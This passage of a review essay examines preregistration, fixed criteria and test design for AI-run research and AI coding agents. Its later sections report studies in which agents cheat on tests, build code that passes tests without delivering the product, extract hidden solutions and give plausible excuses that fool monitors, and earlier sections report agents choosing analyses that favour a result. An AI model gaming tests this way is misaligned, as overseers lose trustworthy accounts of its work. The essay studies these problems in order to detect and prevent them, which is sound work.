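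Miao and colleagues propose comparing each finding with the others that the same data could have produced. In their "agentic bootstrap", many agents with different beliefs analyse one dataset, and the researchers record every analysis the agents consider. The m-value of a reported analysis is twice the share of those analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction, so a low m-value marks an outlier. When they applied this method to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the analyses had an m-value below 0.05.

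The m-value and the replay correction can lead to different conclusions. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value for Luna's finding about support for the unemployed. About 12% of the 811 analyses from 60 runs gave a result at least as negative, so the m-value was 0.23 and the finding looked ordinary. But the replays showed that Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was favourable. Both figures can be right, because the m-value compares different analyses of one dataset, whereas λ is calculated for one analysis across many datasets. A finding can therefore be typical of the results from a dataset even if it is due to chance patterns in that data.

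The m-value also depends on the beliefs researchers assign to the agents. Adding agents that strongly oppose immigration would fill the record with negative results and make a negative finding look less unusual. The m-value is best seen as a way to run a multiverse analysis with little effort, not as a replacement for the p-value.

### Agents that keep to one analysis

The finding that assigned beliefs affect agents' results may not hold for newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Sonnet 4.6 and got much the same result as Miao and colleagues. Among the reports that passed review, 13 of 18 from agents opposed to immigration and 9 of 19 from agents in favour had a significant finding that matched the agent's side. None did when the experiment used the newer Sonnet 5.5 and Luna. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that telling agents to hold anti-immigration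 views changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an analysis by Owen Queen and James Zou, who found that most published findings about language models fade or disappear within 15 months.

Some agents also resist a direct request for a striking result. With the minimum-wage data, Sonnet 5.5 returned to its original analysis in 90% of favourable subsamples and 90% of unfavourable ones, so λ was 1.00 and its p-value needed no correction. For three OpenAI models, λ was between 1.72 and 1.98. Luna was at least twice as likely to choose a particular way of counting employees when that method gave the most significant result. Sonnet usually declined to lead with the most compelling finding, although in its original run it had looked at about 30 results before declining.

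Sonnet may have behaved well partly because it recognised the data, since it mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of the replays. But when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the variables and places, λ rose only to 1.01. A more serious concern is that an agent's restraint on one kind of task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another. Sonnet had reported a significant finding in 74% of the simulated trials with no effects, and Luna, which ignored its assigned beliefs about immigration, had done so in 98%.

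A user can select a favourable analysis even if the agents do not. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses, and the agents differed substantially in the measures they chose. A user could run twenty such agents and publish the most favourable report. If no agent had let the results influence its choice of measures, λ would be about 1 for every report, but the published p-value would still be the most favourable of the twenty.

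## Preregistration for studies that use or are run by AI

A preregistered plan for an experiment on people is usually credible because the data do not exist yet. Experiments on a publicly available language model lack this protection. Suppose a psychologist wants to show that a model is more generous to people who flatter it. She can try fifty versions of her question in an evening for a few dollars, register the one that worked, then run it again the next day and publish the new answers. Her registration predates the published data, but she already knew roughly what they would show.

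The same thing can happen when researchers use a model as an instrument, for example to sort thousands of texts into categories. It can also happen when a company tests its own model, or when an agent runs a whole study.

The economist John Horton and his colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro, in a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister. An experiment on an AI agent is cheap and leaves nearly every choice open. Experiments on people also leave many choices open, but each attempt takes time and money, while standard machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun but have fixed test data and scoring.

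Sceptics can also rerun experiments that are easy to run, which is an advantage. But a sceptic who reruns the psychologist's published question will probably get the published answer. Vaccaro makes this point about shared code, which lets others repeat the analysis a researcher chose but does not reveal the ones she abandoned.

### Registering the prompt and the pilot runs

Vaccaro proposes a template for these experiments. It covers the usual hypotheses and statistical tests, and adds the choices that are peculiar to AI.

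| Part of the plan | What the researcher records | What she could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the date of access | Switch to a model that gives a better result |
| Prompt | Every instruction and example, word for word | Reword the question until the effect appears |
| Settings | The randomness of the output, length limits and number of retries | Rerun the model until the answers fit |
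| Exclusions | How she will treat refusals and unreadable answers | Drop the inconvenient ones |
| Scoring | The version and prompt of any model that marks the answers | Change the marker |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and models she tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | Present the end of a search as a first test |

The pilot history is the only entry that would reveal the psychologist's fifty questions, and outsiders usually cannot check it. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie here, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier. The record is more useful for honest researchers. Trying fifteen prompts is often a sensible way to design an experiment, and readers who know about them can treat the result with more caution.

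To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. For example, people who are first asked whether a river is longer than 10,000 kilometres tend to give higher estimates of its length. She combined nine models, three sets of background instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers to get 2,430 specifications. On her index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

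Much of this variation may be real. Only the outlier rule is a choice about analysis. The other five factors change the experiment itself, and some models may be easier to anchor than others. The problem is using a few specifications to make a claim about language models in general. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, so a researcher could probably find three that agree and present them as evidence that the effect is robust. Vaccaro proposes registering the whole set of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results, and then reporting all the results. A researcher who registers a single specification can draw conclusions only about that specification.

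Vaccaro is somewhat too confident about preregistration's record in psychology, because in one of the three comparisons she cites in its favour, van den Akker and colleagues found no reliable difference.

### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to restore the missing protection:

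1. The researcher develops her procedure on current models, with as much trial and error as she likes.
2. She registers the complete procedure and a rule that defines which future models are eligible.
3. She waits for a company to release an eligible model.
4. She runs the registered procedure on the first one and reports the result.

The rule for selecting models has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues chose general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and excluded small or specialised versions. A rule can also set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. It should specify how many unusable answers justify excluding a model, so that the researcher cannot use them as an excuse to discard an unwelcome result.

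Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model judged whether a person or AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. All dated from 2020, before the public had access to capable language models, so the researchers took the correct share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days to change anyone's diet, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

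They tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings). Some nudged the model towards the false conclusion, such as by suggesting that polished wording might be a sign of AI. Others only changed the randomness of the output or had the model judge ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

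For a model m and a configuration c, let H(m, c) be 1 if the hack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The mitigation rate is the share of successful hacks that fail on the next model:

mitigation rate = #{H(m, c) = 1 and H(next, c) = 0} / #{H(m, c) = 1 and a next model exists}

If the next model gives no usable output for a configuration, the calculation uses the model after it. Thomas and colleagues applied the formula to 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026. They also followed their own protocol, registering the study on 25 March 2026 and running it on xAI's Grok 4.20, which came out six days later.

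| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| Hacks that failed in the registered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Share of all usable results that reached the threshold | About 12% | About 24% |

The last row, counted from Thomas and colleagues' published results, helps to explain the others. In the food-diary task, 27% of hacks carried over to the next model, hardly more than the 24% of all results that reached the threshold, so a configuration's success on one model barely predicted its success on the next. Many of these hacks were probably luck, since a model choosing between the two days at random would pick the second at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that an ordinary significance test would require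 59%, and only two of their food-diary results were that high.

The protocol still helps guard against lucky results because it stops researchers from searching for a configuration that works. A researcher who could try all 11 configurations could have found a successful hack on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable food-diary answers. If she had to commit to one that had worked on the previous model, she would have succeeded about a quarter of the time. A stricter threshold should lower her chance further.

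In the peer-review task, 26% of hacks transferred, about twice the share of all results that reached the threshold. When Thomas and colleagues asked about ten reviews at a time, Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled 3% as AI-written, as did the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model after that, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 13%. Waiting for a new model offers little protection against a bias that many models share.

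A researcher might also choose her configuration strategically. Thomas and colleagues simulated one researcher who registered whichever configuration gave the most extreme result on the latest model, and another who registered the configuration that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of the hacks still failed. When they looked at one company's models at a time, at least half failed, although some of these groups were very small. They also created food-diary samples with real differences, and found that the next model detected those differences about as often as a second run of the same model did.

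For someone who registered on a random day during the study period, the median wait would have been about ten days, which is short by the standards of peer review. Like any preregistration, the protocol still depends on registries to stop researchers from filing many plans in private and reporting the one that worked.

The protocol also doesn't prevent researchers from selecting data that favor their claim. If a researcher picked out food diaries in which the second day really was lower, results from every accurate model would support her false claim about diets in general. The protocol also cannot answer a question about one particular model. Someone who wants to know whether a hospital's current chatbot gives dangerous advice learns little by testing its successor. For an existing model, the replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues may help if an agent rather than a person chose the analysis.

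### Registering evaluations of AI systems

AI evaluations often test one particular model, and the company that built it may run the tests. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out that developers say little in their reports about why they chose certain benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out. The researchers propose a six-phase protocol adapted from a standard method for data-mining projects.

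In the first three phases, the evaluators set their goals and criteria for success, choose their methods and write a project plan. They then register the plan before collecting the main data. In the last three phases, they collect the data, analyse them and draw conclusions. They add a final report to the record beside the original plan, explaining every departure from it. Evaluators may change the plan, and Carro and colleagues expect them to, partly because pilot tests come after registration. In Vaccaro's template, by contrast, the researcher does the pilot work first and then describes it.

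Registration may be public or private. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages evaluators from running a test before registering it, because outsiders may ask for changes to the plan. An evaluator who had already finished would have to ignore the request or redo the work. Reviewers of a registered report provide the same protection, which only works if someone with influence reads the plan in time. A plan that a company keeps private may help its staff think ahead, but it gives outsiders no reason to trust the result.

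Five of the six worked examples in *PREP-Eval* apply the protocol to evaluations that other people had already done, and the sixth is hypothetical. They show how to use the protocol but do not test whether it makes evaluations more honest. Carro and colleagues do not recommend the protocol for urgent tests, purely exploratory work or routine evaluations with settled methods. They also leave open how the results should determine whether a company releases a model, since a 1% error rate might be acceptable in software that sorts photographs and catastrophic in a self-driving car.

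*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent the abilities of AI, is a good example of how to report deviations from a registered plan. The plan was for an independent third reviewer to settle disagreements between the two people classifying the papers. Instead, a language model settled them under the direction of one of those two people. The paper discloses this change, so readers can see that one person had more influence than planned. Smaller deviations are in a time-stamped list that is available only on request.

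### A register of every hypothesis

Each of these plans covers a single study, but an AI system can run thousands. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a central public repository for all AI-generated hypotheses. A system would have to file each hypothesis in machine-readable form before it began any simulation or automated laboratory test. Human researchers often find registration a chore, but software could do it automatically by sending a short message to the repository.

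The repository would supply a count of the attempts, which an individual plan cannot. Suppose a system tests 1,000 false hypotheses overnight and its owner publishes the best result, with a p-value of 0.001. This looks impressive to a reader who thinks it was the only test. But among 1,000 independent tests of false hypotheses, the chance of at least one result that good is 63%. A reader who knew the count could apply the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. The published p-value would rise to 1 and no longer be significant, while a p-value of one in a million would rise only to 0.001.

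If the system also had to file its results, readers could estimate how reliable its findings are as a group. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 tests were significant at the 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about 50 at most, so roughly 70 or more would probably be real effects. If only 50 were significant, there would be no sign that the system had found anything.

A count that covers every laboratory is more valuable if different AI systems tend to produce the same ideas, and Bisht and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They gave 12 models about 100 scientific papers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work. For the materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and one hypothesis from each of ten models contained only 3.6. Laboratories with different AI systems might therefore test the same false idea without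 knowing about one another's failures.

Bisht and colleagues also want to use the repository to train future systems. The systems would learn from failures that publication bias keeps out of journals, and developers could use a record of popular ideas to reward a system for proposing something different.

However, counting hypotheses is not enough if each one permits many analyses, so each entry would need to specify its test as tightly as the binding plan for the phone experiment did. A system could also register every variation it might want, which would be harmless only if readers took all those entries into account.

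Compliance is the larger problem, as Bisht and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that automatic registration would make evasion deliberate, but it would still be easy, because anyone who controls the software can remove the message or run the test before sending it. Some researchers register clinical trials late or not at all, even though these trials involve patients, doctors and an ethics committee. A simulation on a private computer may leave no trace. If people left out mainly their failures, the repository would make their remaining results look better than they were.

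### Software that compares the plan with the paper

AI may also make it easier to check whether researchers kept to their plans, a slow job that reviewers seldom do. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that compares a registration with the finished paper.

The user first chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The software divides both documents into short passages and finds the ones closest in meaning to each item. A language model then uses these passages to classify each item as a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. It does this separately for each item, so that a mistake about the hypothesis does not affect its answer about the statistics. Every verdict comes with exact quotations, which the user can click to see in the original document.

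Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The registered primary outcome was the average change in blood sugar, but the paper reports the share of patients whose blood sugar fell below a certain level. The paper also excludes patients with a kidney score below 45, whereas the registered limit was 30. A busy reviewer could easily miss either change. The tool also flags the sample because the trial recruited 212 patients instead of 300, although the paper discloses that recruitment was slow. The tool cannot find one registered secondary outcome and prompts the user to look for it, since the outcome may be in a supplement.

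As of July 2026, Cummins and colleagues had no formal figures for the tool's accuracy, but their impression was that it is generally very accurate and often catches deviations their team had missed. Accuracy is hard to measure partly because experts disagree about what counts as a deviation, especially when a hypothesis or outcome is vague. Cummins and colleagues therefore plan to test whether the tool agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. They will also try it on artificial papers containing planted inconsistencies.

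Better figures exist for a narrower task. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare the ClinicalTrials.gov entries for 150 trials as they stood just before each trial began with the latest versions, which included results. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Registered outcomes that later disappeared | Found 195 of 203 (96%) |
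| Outcomes that researchers added later | Found 422 of 431 (98%) |
| Outcomes whose definition changed or became more or less complete | Found 97% |
| Share of reported changes that were real | 95% |

Each trial cost between $0.13 and $1.80, depending on the model. One model took 96 seconds per trial, and people then needed about 27 minutes to check its work.

The 95% figure partly reflects how common changes were. Of the 821 outcomes that the software correctly matched between versions, 689 had changed in some way. The published figures imply that the software also reported changes in roughly a quarter of the 132 that had not changed. If only one outcome in five had changed, about half of the changes it reported would be false alarms. The human raters also saw one model's answers while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree.

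Many of the real changes were harmless because researchers had only filled in missing details. Only 13% of the outcomes were completely defined before the trial began, so there was less to compare for the rest. The software also did not distinguish changes made before researchers saw the data from those made after. Ying and colleagues compared structured registry entries, and they expect journal articles to be harder to compare because the description of an outcome may be split between the text and a table.

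Even so, an imperfect tool could be much better than nothing where nobody checks at all, provided that a person follows up its warnings. It would be less trustworthy if used by an author who wanted a clean report. Users of RegCheck choose which items to compare and which language model to use, so an author could try several combinations and submit the most flattering result. A journal could prevent this by fixing those choices and running the comparison itself.

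### When the code departs from the plan

If a paper describes the analysis the researchers meant to run, comparing it with the registered plan will not reveal a mistake in the analysis code. A small study from August 2026 shows how easily such a mistake can go unnoticed. One researcher, relying heavily on AI to write the software, registered a plan to test whether compressing a language model makes it more likely to express distress or leave a conversation. The first results showed no change in the main measure, how often the model left because of aversion or refusal.

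The researcher then used language models to compare the registration with the analysis code and found several discrepancies. The code had included 162 test conversations in the main analysis instead of the registered 154. For another measure, it had used a language model's classification of how conversations ended instead of the registered mechanical record. Correcting this raised the share of conversations whose usual outcome changed under heavy compression from 22% to 32%. The registration also called for excluding invalid answers from every calculation, which the code had never done. None of the corrections changed the study's main conclusions.

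Cummins and colleagues are developing a version of their tool that compares analysis code with the planned analyses. Registering the code, as Röseler proposes, could make a programming error part of the plan. In the August study, a check for malfunctioning models treated a reasonable repeated answer as a fault, so it rejected every version of a second model, including the uncompressed one. The researcher could justify correcting the check because the written plan explained its purpose. Registering both the code and a plain description of its purpose would let outsiders compare the two.

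Even a public record can leave it uncertain whether a criterion was set before the results were seen. For a later check of the measurements, the researcher chose a threshold before seeing the results, but conceded that nobody could verify this because the threshold and the results first appeared in the project's public history in the same update.

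## Tests written first when an AI agent writes the code

A programmer who practises test-driven development writes both the tests and the code, and can read and change the tests at any time. When an AI agent writes the code, someone has to decide separately who writes the tests, whether the agent can see them, and whether it can change them. In their survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) also distinguish choosing what to test from deciding the right answer. For example, an agent testing the leap-year function might sensibly choose the year 1900 but expect the wrong answer.

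### Tests written without sight of the code

Coding agents often write a program and then its tests in the same conversation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this weakens the tests. They had five language models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve short programming problems, and kept only the programs that gave some wrong answers. Of these, they discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, because the faults would be too easy to find.

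Each model then wrote tests both in a continued conversation that already contained the faulty program and in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it. The tests from new conversations detected 25% of the faults, and the tests written after the faulty code detected 14%. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

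The likely reason is that the tests copied the code's errors as expected answers, as happens when a programmer pastes her program's output into a test. Such a test can run the faulty line without exposing the fault. This is an inference, because Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected answers directly, but their other results support it. Tests written from the description alone often exercised the fewest faults and still detected the most. The number of tests does not explain the difference either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had the code and also had to check its own tests, it wrote nearly twice as many tests and detected fewer faults.

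When a model already had the code, adding the description raised detection by only about 2 points. Asking it to reason step by step did not close the gap. On one of the benchmarks, models wrote better tests even from deliberately vague descriptions than from a full description and the code.

The experiment varied whether the model had seen the code when it wrote the tests. The paper presents this as a question of order, but the faulty programs existed before either set of tests. A second agent that knew only the requirements could therefore write equally good tests after the first had finished, as a human tester could. Even the tests written without seeing the code missed about three-quarters of these faults. Konstantinou and colleagues had selected faults that were hard to find, and the same model wrote both the code and the tests, so it could misread the task in the same way twice.

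### Agents that write their own tests

In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes tests before it writes the code, then runs them. It can revise the code, the tests or both for up to ten rounds. They gave it 455 functions to complete in eight real Python projects and judged the results with the projects' own tests, which the agent could not see. With GPT-5-mini, it completed 78% of the functions, compared with 61% for a widely used general-purpose agent on the same model. With two other models, the gains were about 6 or 7 points.

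The two agents differ in more than their use of tests, so Yu and colleagues also removed parts of their own agent to see what each contributed.

| What the agent does | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the code once, without tests | 68% | 74% | 53% |
| Writes tests, then the code, and revises neither | 70% | 76% | 55% |
| Writes the code and revises it, without tests | 72% | 82% | 54% |
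| Writes tests first, then revises only the code | 70% | 80% | 57% |
| Writes tests first, then revises both | 78% | 91% | 59% |

Writing tests first made little difference by itself. In a separate experiment on 224 programming puzzles, telling the models to write tests before the code raised their success rate by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

Freezing the tests, as a strict preregistration would require, removed most of the benefit for two of the three models. The agent's first tests were partly guesses about what the function should do, and an agent that cannot correct a bad guess may break good code to match it. Revising the tests did not harm the evaluation, because the code was judged by the projects' hidden tests, which stayed fixed. The hidden tests were also necessary, since most of the functions the agent got wrong had passed its own final tests.

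Agents working on larger tasks may gain even less from writing tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because these models differ in many other ways, Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models and compared each with its own earlier results.

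| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

Chance could explain every difference in the number of tasks solved, but this does not show that the tests were useless. For Kimi, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each model made only one attempt per task under each instruction, and the agents could still run the tests that came with each project.

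Many of the files that Chen and colleagues counted as tests contained few actual tests. In tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 created such files, it wrote about 20 print statements per task and only about five assertions. Printing a value can help an agent find a bug by showing what the program does, but it does not commit the agent to an answer beforehand.

### Tests the agent can run but not read

If someone else supplies the tests, an agent cannot copy its own mistakes into them, but it may build something that passes the tests and still isn't what the person asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined this in *Building to the Test*, using two versions of GitHub's Copilot coding agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5.

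The agents had to rebuild a table component that lets visitors to a web page sort rows and resize columns. Microsoft had written the original for React, a toolkit for making web pages, and the new version was for Angular, a rival toolkit. The agents could read all of the original code, so its correct behaviour was not in doubt. Their instructions were to build a library, a set of reusable parts that other programmers could put into their own pages.

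Ma and colleagues scored the results with 222 tests, each of which checked one behaviour in a browser, such as whether clicking a column heading twice reverses the order of the rows. A faithful copy would pass them all. The tests needed a page to run on, so they ran on a demonstration page that displayed the table. Ma and colleagues compared three conditions, with three runs per agent in each:

- The agent had no access to the tests.
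- The agent could run the tests, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- The agent could run the tests, and its instructions did not include that caution.

Agents with access saw only the name of each test and whether it passed.

| Condition | Claude: tests passed in each run | Claude: parts missing or unused | GPT-5.5: tests passed in each run | GPT-5.5: parts missing or unused |
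|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

By the number of tests passed, access to the tests helped the agents greatly. Without access, they delivered real libraries that lacked many behaviours, whereas all but one of the runs with access passed at least 221 tests. The agents also did more work when they had the tests. Claude spent 17 to 27 minutes on each run without them and between one and nearly four hours with them.

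The columns for missing or unused parts come from a code audit by Ma and colleagues. For each of four parts of the library (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation), a script checked whether the library contained a working version and whether the demonstration page used it. In 7 of the 12 runs with tests available, at least one part failed the audit. Sometimes the library had no working version. In other cases it had one, but the agent had written a second version inside the demonstration page, and the tests checked only that copy. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

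To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues replaced functions in the libraries with ones that did nothing and reran the relevant tests. When they disabled column resizing in one of GPT-5.5's libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the demonstration page could not have been using the library's resizing code. The same change to one of Claude's libraries made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The researchers disabled all twelve parts that the audit had classified as present but unused, and no test result changed. When they disabled three parts it had classified as in use, tests failed every time.

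This is good evidence that a nearly perfect score can hide a missing product, but it comes from 18 runs on one task, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the problem is. The caution may have helped, since parts were missing or unused in two of six runs with it and five of six without it. But that difference could easily be chance, and the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. In the GPT-5.5 run that passed only 161 tests, the agent never ran the tests, and it produced a real library. That fits the idea that the agents went wrong by working from the test results, though it is only one run.

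The comparison with the no-test condition is also somewhat uneven. Agents in that condition delivered no demonstration page for the tests, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each library and connected it themselves. These agents therefore could not bypass their libraries in the page. They could still leave out parts of a library, and one of Claude's libraries did lack arrow-key navigation, although the published audit does not count this as a failure.

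Ma and colleagues call the tests honest because a faithful library would pass every one. But the instructions also required reusable parts, which no test checked for. A customer could keep the audit as a separate condition for accepting the work, or add a test that builds a new page using only the library. Ma and colleagues did not give the agents such a test. Supplying tests may also reduce other checks. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without the supplied tests, and none in any run with them.

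### Tests that contradict the instructions

Ma and colleagues' agents could not alter the tests, but many working agents can. Some cheat to pass, by tampering with the tests or in other ways, and this cheating is hard to count because a pass may also be honest. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions, as if a test of the leap-year function required it to reject 2024. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the rules, so the ideal score was zero.

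Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. In one, they changed a single expected answer. In the other, they kept the correct test and added a contradictory copy, so that no consistent program could pass both. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter programming problems.

On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one answer was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. With contradictory tests, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. The models cheated much less on the shorter problems, where GPT-5's rate was 2.9% when one answer was wrong.

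Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests and other conditions.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to almost zero | Agents solve fewer |
| Let agents read the tests but not change them | Falls, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Little or no loss |
| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 falls from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench tasks, and from 92% to 1% on short problems | No clear difference on short problems |
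| Allow one submission instead of several | Average falls from 38% to 33% | Average falls from 83% to 80% |

Read-only access to the tests seems a sensible minimum, since it takes little effort and prevents the most direct kind of tampering. It did not stop agents that cheated without editing the tests. Instructions had a large effect on short problems, which is encouraging, but a much smaller one on the realistic tasks, where people are more likely to rely on an agent.

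These rates do not measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, because every task was designed to be impossible to pass without cheating. The models are also from 2025. A newer one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest cheating rate that the independent evaluator METR had recorded for a publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR used different tasks, so its results cannot show whether the rate has risen since GPT-5, but the problem has clearly persisted in better models.

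METR tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 could handle, measured by the time a person would need. Its estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement. The model also extracted hidden solutions, so hiding material from an agent works only if the agent cannot reach it.

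A common way to look for cheating is to keep a second set of tests secret and run them at the end. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested this in *EvilGenie* by giving agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy. They compared secret tests with a check for edited test files and with a language model that judged the agent's work. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the secret tests improved detection only slightly. They reported explicit cheating by agents including OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.

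Secret tests are useful for deciding whether to accept a program, but they are poor at revealing cheating. Programs written honestly fail them too, and an agent that tampered with a test may still have written code that works. The language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Some missed cheating because the agent had given a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

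### Tests that reject correct code

Zhong and colleagues made their tests wrong on purpose, but ordinary benchmarks also contain tests that are wrong by accident. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a description of a problem in an open-source Python project and has to fix it. The agent succeeds if its code passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024.

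OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not specify. In one task, they loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.
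- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the approximately 82 flawed tasks it found are 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and it did not audit the rest. Chen and colleagues used this benchmark for their comparisons, so some correct fixes may have counted as failures, with or without new tests.

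The agents had not written these tests and could neither see nor change them, which protected the tests from tampering but did not make them correct. Programmers had written the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests followed that fix instead of the requirement. Konstantinou and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. Such tests let faulty code pass when they copy a bug in the fix, and reject good code when they copy an arbitrary choice.

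Flawed tests can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the option from a later version of the project. Its success on that task therefore partly reflected its training data.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken. Some tests were too weak rather than too strict, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best score had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high.

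An agent faced with a wrong test needs an option other than failing or cheating. Zhong and colleagues tried letting agents stop and ask a person to review the task, which is similar to a researcher disclosing a flaw in a registered plan. On tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

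An agent can object to a faulty test only if it can see the test. If a hidden test requires a function name nobody mentioned, whoever hides the tests has to find the error some other way. OpenAI's second audit used AI agents to inspect the tests and the failed attempts, then had five engineers review each suspicious task. That is a lot of work, but much of it could happen before anyone uses the tests to judge an agent.

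## Whether the precedents carry over to judging AI-generated research

The argument for judging AI-generated research by criteria fixed in advance depends on five premises:

1. Someone knows the question well enough to write a criterion.
2. The criterion measures what people want to know.
3. The AI system doing the research can neither change the criterion nor see the data that will decide the result.
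4. Whoever reads the result knows how many attempts the system made.
5. Someone compares the result with the original commitment.

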